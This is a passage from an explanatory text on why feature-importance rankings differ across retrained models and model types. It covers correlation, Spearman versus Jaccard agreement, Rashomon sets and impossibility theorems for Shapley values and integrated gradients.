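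To find out whether correlated inputs explain why the rankings differ, we can group them and score each group as a whole, for example by shuffling its members together. If the models agree on the order of the groups but not on the order within them, correlation is the likely cause. In simulations we can also change the correlation and keep everything else fixed, as Hooker and Mentch did.

Retraining the same type of model with only the seed changed measures how much chance in training affects its importance rankings. If the rankings from two forests differ as much as those from a forest and a network, we have no evidence that the type of model matters. Balfaqih and Arief also drew a new training set for each of their 20 runs, so their stability figures combine chance in training with variation in the data.

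The network's architecture also affects how stable its ranking is. In *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability*, García-Velo, Puebla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify quantum states from lists of measurements. Shapley rankings were more stable in fully connected networks than in convolutional ones, which process neighbouring inputs together. The convolutional networks' rankings depended on the order of the measurements in the list.

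### Correlation and chance together

Chance matters most when inputs are strongly correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it matches the importance of the inputs in each model.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when we retrain the model.
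- It is complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order.

If two inputs, x1 and x2, are interchangeable in the data, one training run can produce a model that relies more on x1, and another can produce a model that relies more on x2. Under any protocol, a complete and stable ranking has to put the same input first for both models, so it is wrong about one of them.

How large the difference becomes depends on the type of model. In boosted trees, the first input chosen takes the signal that both inputs share, and later trees fit only what remains. Caraker and colleagues calculate that the first input's importance can exceed the other's by a factor of

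1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation. This is 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9. In a random forest, each tree grows separately and can choose either input, so the difference shrinks as we add trees. By a less formal argument, it falls in proportion to one over the square root of their number. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

They recommend averaging Shapley values over many trained models and reporting a tie when the difference isn't clear. To put two inputs in the right order, they estimate that we need about

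2.71 · σ² / Δ²

models, where Δ is the true difference between the inputs' average scores and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between models. If σ is twice as large as Δ, a single model has a 31% chance of giving the wrong order, assuming normally distributed differences. The formula gives 11 models, which reduces this to 5%.

### Choosing a rank statistic

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

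ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

where n is the number of inputs and d is the difference between an input's two ranks. It gives every position equal weight, although users mostly care about the top few, and this can mislead in both directions.

Suppose two models rank 47 inputs, as in the freight study, and their rankings are identical except that the inputs in places 1 to 5 have swapped with those in places 6 to 10. The correlation between the rankings is still 0.986, although they have no top-five input in common. Now suppose two models rank 66 inputs, as in the glaucoma data, and agree exactly on the top five but rank the other 61 at random. The expected correlation is only 0.21. This may have happened to Harris and Grzes, who thought the unimportant inputs had in effect been ranked at random.

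The overlap between the top inputs is often more useful. Jaccard similarity measures this overlap by dividing the number of inputs in both lists by the number in at least one. Two lists of five that share three inputs score 3/7, or 0.43. In the freight study, rank correlations between the models' average rankings were between 0.83 and 0.98, but the mean Jaccard similarity of their top fives was 0.44. Which model seemed most stable also depended on the statistic. Logistic regression ranked all 47 inputs most consistently from run to run, but the boosted trees and the forest had the most stable top fives, with Jaccard similarities of 0.80 and 0.76.

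The overlap between two lists should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random lists of five from 47 inputs have about 0.5 inputs in common on average. With seven inputs, as in the criminal risk data, any two lists of five share at least three, so a 60% overlap is not evidence that the models agree.

### One model or many good models

Retraining shows how much a ranking varies, but the meaning of that variation depends on whether we want to describe a model or the data. A lender explaining its decisions needs the ranking for the model it uses. An ecologist wants to know which variables carry information about the fish, not which ones a particular network happens to use.

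Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, x3 is independent of them, and the correct answer is x1 + x2 + x3, with all inputs evenly spread between 0 and 1. Then every model of the form

c·x1 + (2 − c)·x2 + x3

makes the same correct predictions. The permutation importance of x1 is c²/6, so it can be anything from 0 to 0.67 as c goes from 0 to 2. The same is true of x2, while x3 scores 0.17 in every model. Any single model would give a definite ranking, but x3 is the only input that all these models need.

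Model class reliance reports such ranges. It finds the lowest and highest permutation importance of each input among all models of a given type whose error is below some limit. A lowest value above zero means that every one of these models relies on the input, and a highest value near zero means that none relies on it much. Averaging importance across models can hide whether they all rely on an input. For example, when averaged over evenly spread values of c, x1 and x2 each score 0.22 and rank above x3, although a model can do without either of them.

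Researchers call a set of almost equally good models a Rashomon set. The Rashomon Importance Distribution also accounts for uncertainty about the data. We draw many new samples from the data, find the good models for each sample, and report how an input's importance varies across all of them. This is most practical for small decision trees, because a computer can list the good ones. For a deep network, we can train only a few of the possible models, so the true range of importance may be wider than the one we see.

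Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance*, get many versions of a deep network from one training run:

1. Train the network so that each weight in the last layer has a probability distribution instead of a single value.
2. Draw many sets of these weights, and for each one calculate the covariance between each input and the outputs. This is more stable than a regression when inputs are strongly correlated.
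3. For each input, calculate how much the distribution of the other inputs' effects changes when this input's effect is zero.
4. Divide by the total over all inputs to get the scores.

The scores account for correlated inputs but don't measure the size of an effect. If an input's estimated effect is unrelated to the others, setting that effect to zero changes nothing in step 3, so the input scores zero however strong its effect is. The method also keeps the earlier layers' weights fixed, so it covers only some of the networks that would fit the data.

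### What a score can't guarantee

Even for one fixed model, a user may not be able to answer their question from an importance score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, considered questions about what would happen near a particular case, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan. Their main theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the baseline average. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

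Two models with one input show the problem. Suppose x is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and we want to explain the case x = 0.75:

- Model A is x.
- Model B is 3·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 0.5) − 0.5.

Both models output 0.75 for this case and 0.5 on average, so x has a Shapley value of 0.25 in each. But raising x a little increases model A's output and lowers model B's, so the positive Shapley value doesn't show in which direction to change x.

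The general proof also keeps the model's behaviour fixed near the case and changes it further away until the score reaches any chosen value. This requires the baseline to include some values outside the neighbourhood of the case, and the class of models to be flexible enough to allow the change. ReLU networks with enough units are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, because their slope is the same everywhere. Model B needs only two hidden units, so the problem can arise in a very small shallow network.

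Now suppose a user tries to tell two kinds of behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, using only the score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the lowest chance of answering "rising" across all models that rise, and specificity is the lowest chance of answering "falling" across all models that fall. No method of reading the scores has a better guarantee than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both.

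These may be worst cases that training rarely produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten trained networks on each of eight datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Plain slopes, smoothed slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. They propose changing the input and running the model instead. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect at least 90% of the effects they looked for, with no false alarms.

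Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions for other cases. They proved that Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Slopes are uninformative for smooth functions in general but informative if the function can't be too steep or curved.

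In these results, a model's simplicity matters more than its type. A small network with moderate weights can't curve very sharply, so its slope at one input gives some information about nearby inputs. Knowing only that a model is a network or a tree isn't enough to establish this. A ranking can still summarise average effects over a dataset, but a high rank doesn't guarantee that changing the input would change a particular prediction.

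### Pixels and words

Averaging over a dataset makes sense only if an input means the same thing in every case, which is true of age but usually not of a pixel. Lin and Fukuyama also trained a decision tree, XGBoost and a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, and found no agreement on which pixels mattered most. The network was the most accurate, at 98%, but its Shapley values didn't form a clear group for every digit. Lin and Fukuyama explain that it recognises curves and edges wherever they appear. The same stroke covers different pixels in different images, so its scores fall on different pixels too.

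If we move a digit one pixel to the right, the network may still recognise the same strokes, but the importance scores move to different pixels. Averaging the scores over many such images blurs them, so the top pixel in the average may not be the most important one in any image. A ranking of pixels can still be useful for a single image.

Ranking word positions also makes little sense, because the third word of one review may be "never" and the third word of another may be "film". We could instead average each word's scores wherever it appears, but a word's effect often depends on its neighbours. In the earlier example, "fails" lowered a positive score on its own and raised it after "never".

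Agreement between explanation methods also depends on the size of the pieces they score. On photographs, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of an image, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Because these are different pairs of methods, the use of segments may not explain the whole difference. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

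Many researchers therefore study the signals inside large image and language networks instead of ranking the inputs. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. A researcher might look for a pattern of unit outputs that appears whenever an image contains a curve in any position, then change that pattern and see whether the prediction changes. There is little to study this way in a forest, because each split applies directly to an input.
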